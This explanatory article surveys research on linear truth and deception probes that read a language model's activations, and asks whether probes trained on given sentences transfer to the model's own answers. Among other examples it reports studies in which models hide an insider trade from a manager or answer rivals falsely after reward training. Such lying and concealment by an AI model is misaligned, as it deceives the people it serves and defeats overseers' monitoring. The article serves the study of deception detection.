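# Do belief probes trained on given text transfer to a model's own assertions?

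## What is a belief probe, and what would count as transfer?

A belief probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a sentence and turns them into a score for whether the model treats that sentence as true. Researchers build these probes because a model's words are weak evidence of what it internally treats as true. A chatbot may state a falsehood because it never learned the truth, or despite internal computations that mark the statement as false, and its output can look the same in both cases. Most belief probes are trained on sentences produced by a person, a template or another model, such as "The city of Hanoi is in Poland", each labeled true or false. Researchers hope to use them to check what the model itself asserts when it answers a question, reasons through a problem or lies. A probe transfers if it still works on the model's own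 assertions after being trained on sentences from other sources.

### How a probe is built

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates a token's vector using that vector and those of earlier tokens, but not later ones. The model uses the last layer's vector at the final token to compute a probability for every possible next token. To write, it picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The vector at a given token and layer is called an *activation*. In a large model, an activation holds thousands of numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning on their own.

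To build a statement probe, a researcher feeds the model sentences of known truth value and saves one activation for each, usually from the last token. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain that in "The earth is round", the activation at "The" cannot contain anything about the rest of the sentence, while the one at "round" can draw on all of it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use the full stop instead, because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by that word, so that sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false. Researchers choose the layer by trial. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 800 true and 800 false sentences and chose layers 30 and 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, after testing probes at different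 layers on datasets not used to fit them.

Then comes the fitting. Write $h$ for an activation and $y$ for its label, 1 for true and 0 for false. Logistic regression looks for a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that give each sentence a probability of being true:

$$p(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The product $w\cdot h$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make this quantity small:

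$$-\sum_i\big[\,y_i\log p(h_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\,\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum penalises confident errors. The last term penalises large weights, which matters when a probe has thousands of weights and only 1,600 sentences to learn from. Training the probe does not change the language model.

A second method needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the true sentences ($\mu^+$) and of the false ones ($\mu^-$), and take the difference:

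$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad s(h)=\theta\cdot h$$

If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (2, 1) for true sentences and (0, 1) for false ones, then $\theta$ would be (2, 0). The average true sentence would score 4 and the average false one 0. A new sentence at (1.5, 4) would score 3, which is closer to the true average. Its second number wouldn't affect the score because the second number in $\theta$ is 0.

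Logistic regression and difference of means both produce a *truth direction*, a line through activation space along which true and false sentences separate, but the two directions can differ. If the sentences also vary in topic, and the direction for topic is not perpendicular to the direction for truth, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference. This helps on more sentences of the same sort, but Marks and Tegmark argue that the tilted line can miss the direction in which the model represents truth, so they prefer the difference of means.

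### Ranking and threshold

The six example sentences below show how researchers grade a probe. Their scores are invented and are given before applying $\sigma$, so zero corresponds to a probability of one half.

| Sentence | Label | Score in the training format | Score inside a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Seven is larger than two. | true | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Comets orbit the sun. | true | 0.5 | 3.0 |
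| Chicago is in Canada. | false | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Rome is a country. | false | −2.0 | 0.5 |

The usual metric is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores above a randomly chosen false one. In the training format, the true sentences about Paris and seven score above all three false ones, while the one about comets scores above two but below the one about Chicago. The true sentence therefore scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value near zero means that the probe separates true sentences from false ones but scores the false ones higher in almost every pair. Reversing the sign of every score in the table, for example, would change the AUROC to 1/9.

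A monitor needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't show where to set it. With a threshold of zero, the monitor flags every sentence that scores below zero as false. In the training format, it catches two of the three false sentences (a recall of 2/3) and flags no true ones (a false positive rate of zero). In the chat, every score is 2.5 higher. All nine comparisons come out the same, so the AUROC is still 0.89, but the monitor now flags nothing. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would fix this, but finding that number requires labelled examples from the new setting, and labelled lies are hard to get.

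This happens with real probes. Sturgeon and colleagues found that chat formatting shifts the absolute level of probe scores, so they compare differences between groups of sentences, on a scale where the average false sentence scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold, their main deception probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. When they used activations from two layers later, the probe still separated honest from deceptive responses reasonably well, but it caught almost none of the deceptive responses on two test sets in which the model hides an insider trade from its manager. A probe reported to "transfer" with a high AUROC may therefore be unusable in deployment.

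### Four things a score might track

At least four properties of the sentence "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" might move a probe's score: whether it is true, whether the model treats it as true, whether it is likely text (the model gives those words a high probability at that point), and whether the speaker is being honest. The sentence is false, because the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed filled space, does not exist. Changing the setting in which the sentence appears can change some of these properties without changing the others.

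| Where the sentence appears | True? | Model treats it as true? | Likely text? | Speaker honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A present-day model reads it in a lecture from 1870 | no | no | yes | yes |
| A present-day model reads it in a new textbook whose author sincerely believes it | no | no | no | yes |
| A present-day model writes it to a pupil, on instructions to mislead | no | no | yes | no |
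| A model trained only on books from before 1880 writes it in answer to a question | no | yes | yes | yes |

In a typical training set, these four properties occur together. The true sentences are well-known facts that the model has learned, they tend to be likely text, and no one is trying to deceive. A probe can therefore score perfectly by tracking any of the four. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties a probe might track, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and contains no negation". They point out that better data can rule out only some of these, because researchers can label only sentences whose truth is settled. Likelihood is easier to separate from truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false. In one set of negated sentences, Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of −0.89 between truth and the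 probability of the text.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how far this ambiguity can mislead. In its experiment, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the task calls for, because the two always match with allies and always differ with rivals. When this probe was tested on conversations with rivals, using a model that reward training had taught to answer rivals falsely every time, its AUROC for the true bit was 0.006. That looks as though the model had hidden or erased the truth, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may simply read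 a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt states it outright.

Researchers train separate probes for the fourth property, honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and finds that they differ most in their training data. Some are trained on true and false statements. Others are trained on the same statement placed after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest, so that its truth stays fixed while the speaker's supposed intent changes. The second kind are deception probes, and their success does not automatically count as success for statement probes.

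### What "belief" means here

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that the second column of that table describes anything. They argue that a language model only predicts which words follow which, so it doesn't judge anything to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, but humans track the truth in many matters because doing so helps them reproduce.

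Text prediction could plausibly lead to something similar. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) trains a one-layer network on sequences that each contain two facts, either both correct or both random. If the first fact is wrong, the second will be unpredictable, so the network learns to encode whether the first was true and to lower its confidence about the second when it wasn't. This is a reason to expect some truth-related signal inside a model, but less clearly a reason to call that signal belief, since the network uses it to predict what sort of text comes next.

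Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each a matter of degree:

- *accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer;
- *coherence*: it gives the same verdict on paraphrases, and compatible verdicts on a sentence and its negation;
- *uniformity*: one way of decoding it works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers;
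- *use*: the model draws on it in producing its output.

A probe cannot establish the last condition by itself. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle whose stock tips are reliably wrong. His nephew can forecast well by reversing them, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and keeps investing by his own tips. Similarly, a probe might extract from a model's activations an accurate answer that the model never acts on. The direct check is to alter the activation along the truth direction and see whether the model's output changes to match.

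As a working definition, a model might be said to believe a sentence to the extent that some internal state marks the sentence as it marks familiar truths, still does so when the sentence is paraphrased, and influences what the model goes on to write. Sturgeon and colleagues use the word similarly, as shorthand, and concede that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead. Alongside the probe scores, they test whether the model stands by a claim when challenged and whether it later reasons from that claim. This use of the word can leave open whether language models have beliefs in the sense that people do.

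### From given text to the model's own

Text is *on-policy* if the model under study generated it and *off-policy* otherwise. A *prefilled response* is off-policy text that the researcher writes into the model's turn of the conversation, as though the model had said it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their main probe on prefilled facts and tested it on responses the model wrote itself. They criticise earlier work on truth probes for testing mostly on text written by people. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the Deception Team at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, sees a possible use for prefilled responses. An overseer could ask the model whether it had answered candidly, write "yes" as its reply, and check whether that "yes" registers as a lie. The team considers it an open question whether this can work.

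A model's activations depend only on the tokens so far, not on who wrote them. If a researcher copies out a model's answer and feeds it back after the same prompt, the model computes the same activations again, apart from rounding. In practice, given text and a model's own assertions differ in which sentences they contain. A model mostly writes words it assigned high probability in the context leading up to them, whereas a prefilled sentence can be one the model would almost never have produced.

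A fair test of transfer also keeps the probe fixed. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 variants of its instructions and refitted the probe for each, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted on a separate reference prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials, so most of the apparent change came from the refitting.

With the probe frozen, the tests grow harder in roughly this order.

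1. **A given sentence in new wording.** The text still comes from outside and its truth value is known. Truth and belief nearly always agree, so success is simply a ranking that holds up, and preferably a threshold that does too.
2. **The model's honest answer.** The model now chooses the words, and sometimes it is sincerely wrong. A probe that tracks truth should score the mistake low; a probe that tracks belief should score it high. The result that would please someone hunting for errors is thus awkward for anyone who wants to call the score a belief, unless the model held the right answer somewhere and failed to use it.
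3. **Its reasoning.** A chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer, is full of suppositions, unfinished sums and claims that it withdraws three lines later. What the model treats as true may change between one sentence and the next, and a label for the final answer does not settle the label for each step.
4. **A role it plays.** A model speaking as Charles Darwin may assert that the aether carries light. If the role has changed only the words, a belief probe should still give the sentence a low score. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, and in that case a high score would be the correct reading.
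5. **A lie.** The model asserts something that it represents as false, so the text pulls one way and a belief probe should point the other. Smith and colleagues keep this apart from simple error and also from strategic deception, in which the model is trying to bring about a false belief in someone for a purpose. To grade the probe here, a researcher needs evidence of what the model believed that does not come from the probe. Otherwise a high score on a supposed lie could mean that the probe failed, or that the model believed what it wrote.

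## What does a probe learn from true and false statements?

A probe can learn only the differences that its training sentences contain, so the way those sentences are written matters a lot. Marks and Tegmark deliberately wrote plain ones. Each of their main datasets has one template and one topic, and covers facts that the models they studied, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, almost certainly knew. A typical true sentence is "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and a typical false one is "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" ("silla" means chair). Obscure facts would have made it hard to separate whether a model knows something from whether its activations mark what it knows as true.

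The datasets also prevent some shortcuts. For each false sentence about a city, Marks and Tegmark drew the country at random, in proportion to its frequency in the true sentences. Otherwise a probe might have learned that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. They paired several datasets with versions that state the opposite, using "is not in" for "is in" or "smaller than" for "larger than". They also joined pairs of city sentences with "and" or "or". Each half of an "and" sentence is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, so that the whole sentence is true half the time.

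### From numbers to Spanish

In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. This held for all three fitting methods that Marks and Tegmark tried. The two kinds of sentence share almost no vocabulary and no subject matter, so a surface feature seems unlikely to explain the transfer.

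How the models separated true statements from false ones depended on their size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing two numbers were grouped by features such as whether they contained the word "eighty", rather than by truth. In the 13-billion model, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so a probe trained on one kind would label true statements of the other kind as false and false ones as true. In the 70-billion model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

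Marks and Tegmark suggest that as models get larger, they represent more abstract properties, passing through intermediate ones. One candidate for an intermediate property is close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China". A feature that tracks it would be equally high for "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China", so it would match truth perfectly in affirmative sentences but be wrong for every negated one. Training on sentences together with their opposites should cancel such a feature, and it did improve transfer in their tests.

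### Changing the activation

To find out whether the model uses the information that a probe reads, Marks and Tegmark altered activations and watched the output. They gave the model a few statements, each followed by "This statement is:" and TRUE or FALSE, and then one more to judge, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and copied activations, one at a time, from the Toronto run into the Chicago run. Copying affected the output at the name of the city, the end of the sentence, and the final token, where the model forms its answer. The activations at the end of the sentence seemed to store its truth value, so the probes read from there.

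The main experiment adds the truth direction to those activations when the sentence is false, scaled so that, by the probe's measure, the average false sentence becomes the average true one. Let $D$ be the average of the model's probability for TRUE minus its probability for FALSE. The effect of the intervention is then

$$\frac{D^{*}_{\text{false}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}$$

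where the star marks false sentences after the change. A value of 0 means that nothing happened, and 1 means that the model calls false sentences TRUE as confidently as it does real truths. Subtracting the direction from true sentences gives the reverse test. Marks and Tegmark ran both on the Spanish sentences, with these results for the 13-billion model:

| Training sentences | Difference of means: false to true | Difference of means: true to false | Logistic regression: false to true | Logistic regression: true to false |
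|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A direction learned from cities can thus almost completely reverse the model's answers about Spanish vocabulary. Logistic regression classifies the Spanish sentences about as well as the difference of means does, but it changes the model's answers much less, so good classification doesn't guarantee that a probe has found what the model uses. The two methods came closer in the 70-billion-parameter model. The fourth row is puzzling because adding "smaller than" made the probes better at classifying Spanish sentences but worse at changing the model's output.

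The last row tests the rival explanation that probes track how plausible text is. Its training set contains no factual claims, only passages that end in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token. A probe trained on it does well on the Spanish sentences, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance where they diverge, as in negated sentences. Probes trained on cities and their negations do well on the negated sentences, so they must be detecting something besides likelihood.

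The interventions separate truth from likelihood less clearly. Intervening along the likelihood direction also shifted the model's verdicts substantially, by 0.70 and 0.54, and Marks and Tegmark leave open why. They intervened only on sentences where likely and true nearly coincide, so the causal results are weaker evidence against plausibility than the classification results are. Intervening on negated sentences would have been a better test.

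### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that probes can fail badly on negated statements. They reimplemented Azaria and Mitchell's method, which uses small neural networks instead of linear probes, on an earlier 33-billion-parameter Llama model. After training on topics such as animals, companies and inventions, the probes correctly classified 81 to 83% of a separate set of scientific facts. Inserting "not", as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", reduced accuracy to between 37 and 41%.

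A probe that ignored "not" would classify a sentence and its negation the same way, and would score about 18% on the negated set. These probes scored higher than that, but still below the 50% expected from guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60%.

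They chose negation for a philosophical reason as well as a practical one. Formal theories of belief assign degrees of belief to a collection of propositions that includes the negation of each member, and the degrees must fit together. If $P(s)$ is how strongly someone believes $s$, then

$$P(s)+P(\text{not } s)=1.$$

If a probe gives high scores to both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", those scores cannot be degrees of belief in either sentence, no matter how well the probe sorts affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann expect that training on more negated sentences would produce better probes, but they don't expect it to rule out every other property a probe might track.

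Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a second direction. They model the activation at the end of a sentence as

$$a\approx\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for sentences on the same topic, such as cities, and captures what the true and false ones have in common. The number $\tau$ is +1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. The polarity $p$ is +1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it contains a negation. The general truth direction $t_G$ shifts the activations of true sentences one way and false ones the other, whatever their polarity. The polarity-sensitive truth direction $t_P$ also shifts them in opposite directions, but those directions are swapped for sentences that contain a negation.

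Suppose each activation has two components, $\mu$ is zero, $t_G=(1,0)$ and $t_P=(0,1.5)$. The table gives the scores from two difference-of-means probes, one trained only on affirmative sentences and the other on both affirmative and negated sentences.

| Sentence | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ | Activation | Affirmative-only probe | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.5) | 6.5 | 2 |
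| Paris is in Poland. | −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, −1.5) | −6.5 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Poland. | +1 | −1 | −1 | (1, −1.5) | −2.5 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1, 1.5) | 2.5 | −2 |

The affirmative-only probe learns the direction (2, 3), a mixture of $t_G$ and $t_P$. It gets both negated sentences backwards, which happens whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. In the probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences, the contributions of $t_P$ cancel. The $\tau p$ column, which shows what $t_P$ responds to, is +1 whenever the sentence puts Paris together with France, with or without a "not". This is the pattern we would expect from Marks and Tegmark's close association.

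Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, made by adding the affirmative and negated directions, had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated sentences.

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in models from the Llama and Gemma families. Their classifier, built on $t_G$, classifies simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, it was also 95% accurate on 52 scenarios where the model itself writes lies after some context, compared with 79% for logistic regression. An earlier abstract reported 82% accuracy on lies, and with so few scenarios neither figure is very reliable.

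The prominence of $t_P$ varies by layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, compared the two directions at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounts for about 33%, and by the middle layers $t_G$ dominates. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the computation, not a fixed property of the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that transfer across negation improves with the capability of the model. Levinstein and Herrmann's result therefore partly reflects the capability of the model they had in 2023, but that is little reason to leave negated sentences out of the training data.

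There may be more than two directions. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) finds three in Llama 2: one for truth, one for the truth of the sentence with any "not" removed, and one for the presence of "not". A reader asked Bürger whether $t_G$ might be a blend of features that would stop varying together on, for example, French text. Bürger replied that nobody can exclude this without testing every possible change, though $t_G$ carries over to new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a model contains directions of every degree of generality, from fully general to specific to one domain.

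### Facts the model does not know

All of these experiments rely on well-known facts. Vicidomini tested facts that a model is less likely to know, using pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, then found the single direction along which these differences are largest. The table compares the AUROC of that direction with that of logistic regression on the same Qwen2.5-1.5B activations.

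| Sentences | Single direction | Logistic regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, a more obscure collection | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts. Vicidomini concludes that truth occupies more dimensions when the model knows less, and reports the same trend within families of models. In this table, though, the gap attributable to ignorance grows by only 0.011, starting from 45 pairs. The large increase comes from mixing two kinds of material, which suggests that the direction changes with the subject matter.

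Counting dimensions this way is also difficult because logistic regression, too, scores sentences along one direction, which it chooses using the labels. The gap shows that the direction in which paired sentences differ most is not always the one that best separates true from false, which could happen even if truth doesn't spread into extra dimensions. The fall in both columns is easier to interpret, because a probe has less to detect when a model hasn't learned the mother tongue of some minor historical figure.

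Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that statements a model has no knowledge about need their own class, separate from true and false. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never included the name Bissau does not treat it as false. Training a probe on that label teaches it about geography rather than about what the model believes. A two-way probe also has to score every sentence on a scale from false to true, and a score in the middle could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe is poor.

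Their alternative sorts sentences into true, false and neither. Sentences in the third class use invented names that no model can have learned anything about, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They train three classifiers, each separating one class from the other two, and convert the results into a probability for each class. The classifiers look at every token instead of only the last, because the truth value of "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is settled at "Latvia" and the signal may fade before the full stop. A calibration step then turns the probabilities into a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, so an uncertain case can be labelled "true or neither".

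Across 16 models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a signal for the third class distinct from those for true and false. They also found that the signals for true and false are not symmetrical, and that common probes sometimes do worse than asking the model. These results are a good reason to give probes a way to abstain, but weaker evidence that models represent suspended judgement. The name of the unknown city "Staakess" is also a strange string of letters, and the third signal might reflect only that strangeness. Real but obscure places that the model demonstrably knows nothing about would make a better test.

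### How predicting text could produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* hypothesizes that a system trained to predict text learns to separate true from false because falsehoods cluster. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second. The paper's evidence comes from news articles in which annotators marked events as certainly having happened or certainly not. Two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. This is at best indirect evidence about false assertions, because an article can truthfully report that something did not happen.

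The toy model, the one-layer network trained on pairs of facts, isolates the mechanism. Each training sequence has four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$: a subject and its attribute, then another subject and its attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. With many possible attributes, a network that tells the two cases apart reduces its average prediction error on $y'$ by

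$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho),$$

which is one bit per sequence when half the sequences are correct, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

To make this saving, the network must compare the attribute it reads with the one it has memorised. Write $e_z$ for the vector that marks token $z$ in the input, $u_z$ for the vector that raises the predicted probability of $z$, and $g(x)$ for the correct attribute of $x$. Training shapes the network's weight matrix $W$ so that, roughly,

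$$We_x=-\alpha\,e_x+\beta\,u_{g(x)},\qquad We_y=\alpha\,e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta\,u_y,$$

where $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ belongs, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers. (The paper allows different values in the two equations.) Reading "France" subtracts the mark for France and raises the score of "Paris". Reading "Paris" adds the mark for France and lowers the score of "Paris". The network adds the two results together, so after "France Paris" everything cancels. After "France Rome" the sum is

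$$-\alpha\,e_{\text{France}}+\alpha\,e_{\text{Italy}}+\beta\,u_{\text{Paris}}-\beta\,u_{\text{Rome}},$$

which has length 2 if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. A false pair leaves a residue, and a true one leaves none.

The last step is normalisation, a standard operation that rescales every vector to a fixed length. A vector with a residue shrinks more, and so do the components that true and false sequences share, such as the mark for a token's position. A linear probe can separate true from false by the size of those shared components. Rescaling also makes the network's next prediction sharper after a true pair and flatter after a false one. The paper proves that, in this model, no linear probe could separate the two cases without normalisation.

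In experiments that train every part of a small network, the network memorises which attribute goes with which subject in relatively few steps, and the linear separation appears later. The simplified theory predicts this separation even when every training sequence is correct, because the cancelling pattern still forms. But when a network that could adjust its attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier tokens, was trained only on correct sequences, it soon stopped using the first pair to predict the second and handled false sequences badly.

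### True, or commonly said?

In the toy model, the correct attribute is defined as the one that appears most often with its subject. If the training text usually put Rome after France, "France Rome" would cancel and "France Paris" would leave the residue. The mechanism therefore signals whether a statement agrees with the most common claims in the training text. This goes well beyond the likelihood of the next word, but it is not obviously the same as truth.

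That signal might still count as belief, since most people also know the capital of Mongolia only because they have read it somewhere. A probe that tracks what the model treats as true will differ from one that tracks what people commonly say only when the model has learned that a common claim is wrong. For example, "Humans use only ten per cent of their brains" appears in a lot of text, but a capable model will label it false when asked. The first probe should give the sentence a low score, and the second should give it a high one.

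Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their probes may be tracking what is widely believed, because they avoided controversial sentences. TruthfulQA concentrates on popular misconceptions, but Vicidomini's table pools it with CounterFact, and the mixing could by itself explain the drop to 0.638. On present evidence, a high probe score for a well-known fact in the later layers of a capable model probably means that the sentence agrees with what the model has stored about its subject. Sentences about cities cannot show whether the model would still treat the sentence as true if popular opinion contradicted it.

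The interventions are the best argument for the stronger reading because they show that changing the activation changes the model's verdict. But in those experiments the model was only labeling someone else's sentence TRUE or FALSE, in a prompt that had just demonstrated how to do so. The link seems weaker for text the model writes itself. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* cites one study in which pushing activations along a truth direction made a model's answers more truthful, and another in which a model's predictions sometimes disagreed with the truth value it encoded.

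## Does the probe survive a change of wording, task or context?

A model's own answer can differ from a training sentence such as "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" in more than who wrote it. It may use different wording, belong to a different task, follow a long conversation and appear between chat markers. Researchers can study these changes using only given text. If one of them makes a probe fail, the probe will probably fail on the model's own answers too, whatever the model believes.

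### New wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed how statements were written while trying to preserve their meaning. They added up to five typos, inserted stray punctuation as often as every five characters, reordered clauses to imitate Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), and machine-translated the sentences into French and Spanish. They also negated sentences, which swaps the true and false labels. Some of the statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's collection of simple facts. The others each joined a question from one of three question-answering benchmarks to one of its possible answers.

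To estimate how much a statement resembles a model's training data, they used perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $P(u_i\mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. High perplexity should mean that the text is unfamiliar to the model. Haller and colleagues checked this on OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that higher-perplexity versions of the statements contained word sequences that were rarer in that data (a correlation of −0.69).

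They trained a new probe on each altered version, so they were testing whether true and false statements could still be separated at all. A probe trained on clean text is very unlikely to do better than one trained on the altered text itself, so their results give a rough upper limit on how well a probe would transfer.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the simple facts, the probes started at an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarise the decline as a slope, where zero means that surface changes make no difference. The slope was −0.43 for linear probes, −0.46 for small neural networks and −0.64 when they asked the model whether the statement was correct. The slope varied a lot between models. With neural-network probes, it was −0.07 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and −1.53 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This seems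 at odds with Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes transfer better in larger models.

Haller and colleagues also found a decline on the questions that the Llama model answered correctly in MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in many subjects. The probes' AUROC was higher on these questions than on the full set, but it fell at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53.

Haller and colleagues conclude that a model's representation of truth depends on superficial resemblance to its training data. Translation barely changed perplexity but still lowered the AUROC considerably, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Some alterations may destroy information, since a typo can turn a city's name into one the model doesn't recognize. They also always used the layer that worked best on clean text, although a model might need more layers to process garbled text.

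Negation only slightly reduced the retrained probes' performance. This suggests that when Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated sentences, the activations still contained the information, but the probes had learned the wrong way to extract it.

Whether a probe still works on reworded text without retraining seems to depend on how much of the text changes. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on the original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on rephrased answers to new questions, but the rephrasing only added words such as "To be precise" before the answer. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reworded the questions, and its probes' AUROC fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59. That experiment used models fine-tuned to give wrong answers, and its probes may have learned to recognise particular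 questions, so rewording would probably affect probes trained on varied statements less.

### Another task

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on seven question-answering datasets, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. The model under study wrote both the training and the test answers, so authorship stayed the same when the task changed. A language model marked the answers as correct or incorrect. Probes trained on one general-knowledge dataset worked fairly well on others, but those trained on biology and mathematics transferred poorly.

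Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are at right angles. The probes for TriviaQA and NQ, two general-knowledge datasets, had a similarity above 0.7. Among probes trained with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, most pairs had less than 15% overlap in the remaining weights.

Mixing tasks did not solve the problem. A probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues then looked for the best weighted sum of the six separate probes,

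$$\theta=\alpha_1\theta_1+\dots+\alpha_6\theta_6,$$

choosing the $\alpha$ values with labelled answers from the seventh task, and this also fell short. So did a more elaborate system that routes each activation among 16 small neural networks, which performed about as well as a plain linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

Thresholds also transferred badly. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a task it had not seen. With the default threshold, probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and 69% or more in a fifth of cases. They accepted only 52% of right answers. With a cautious method of setting thresholds, designed for multiple tasks, probes accepted 9% of wrong answers but only 24% of right ones.

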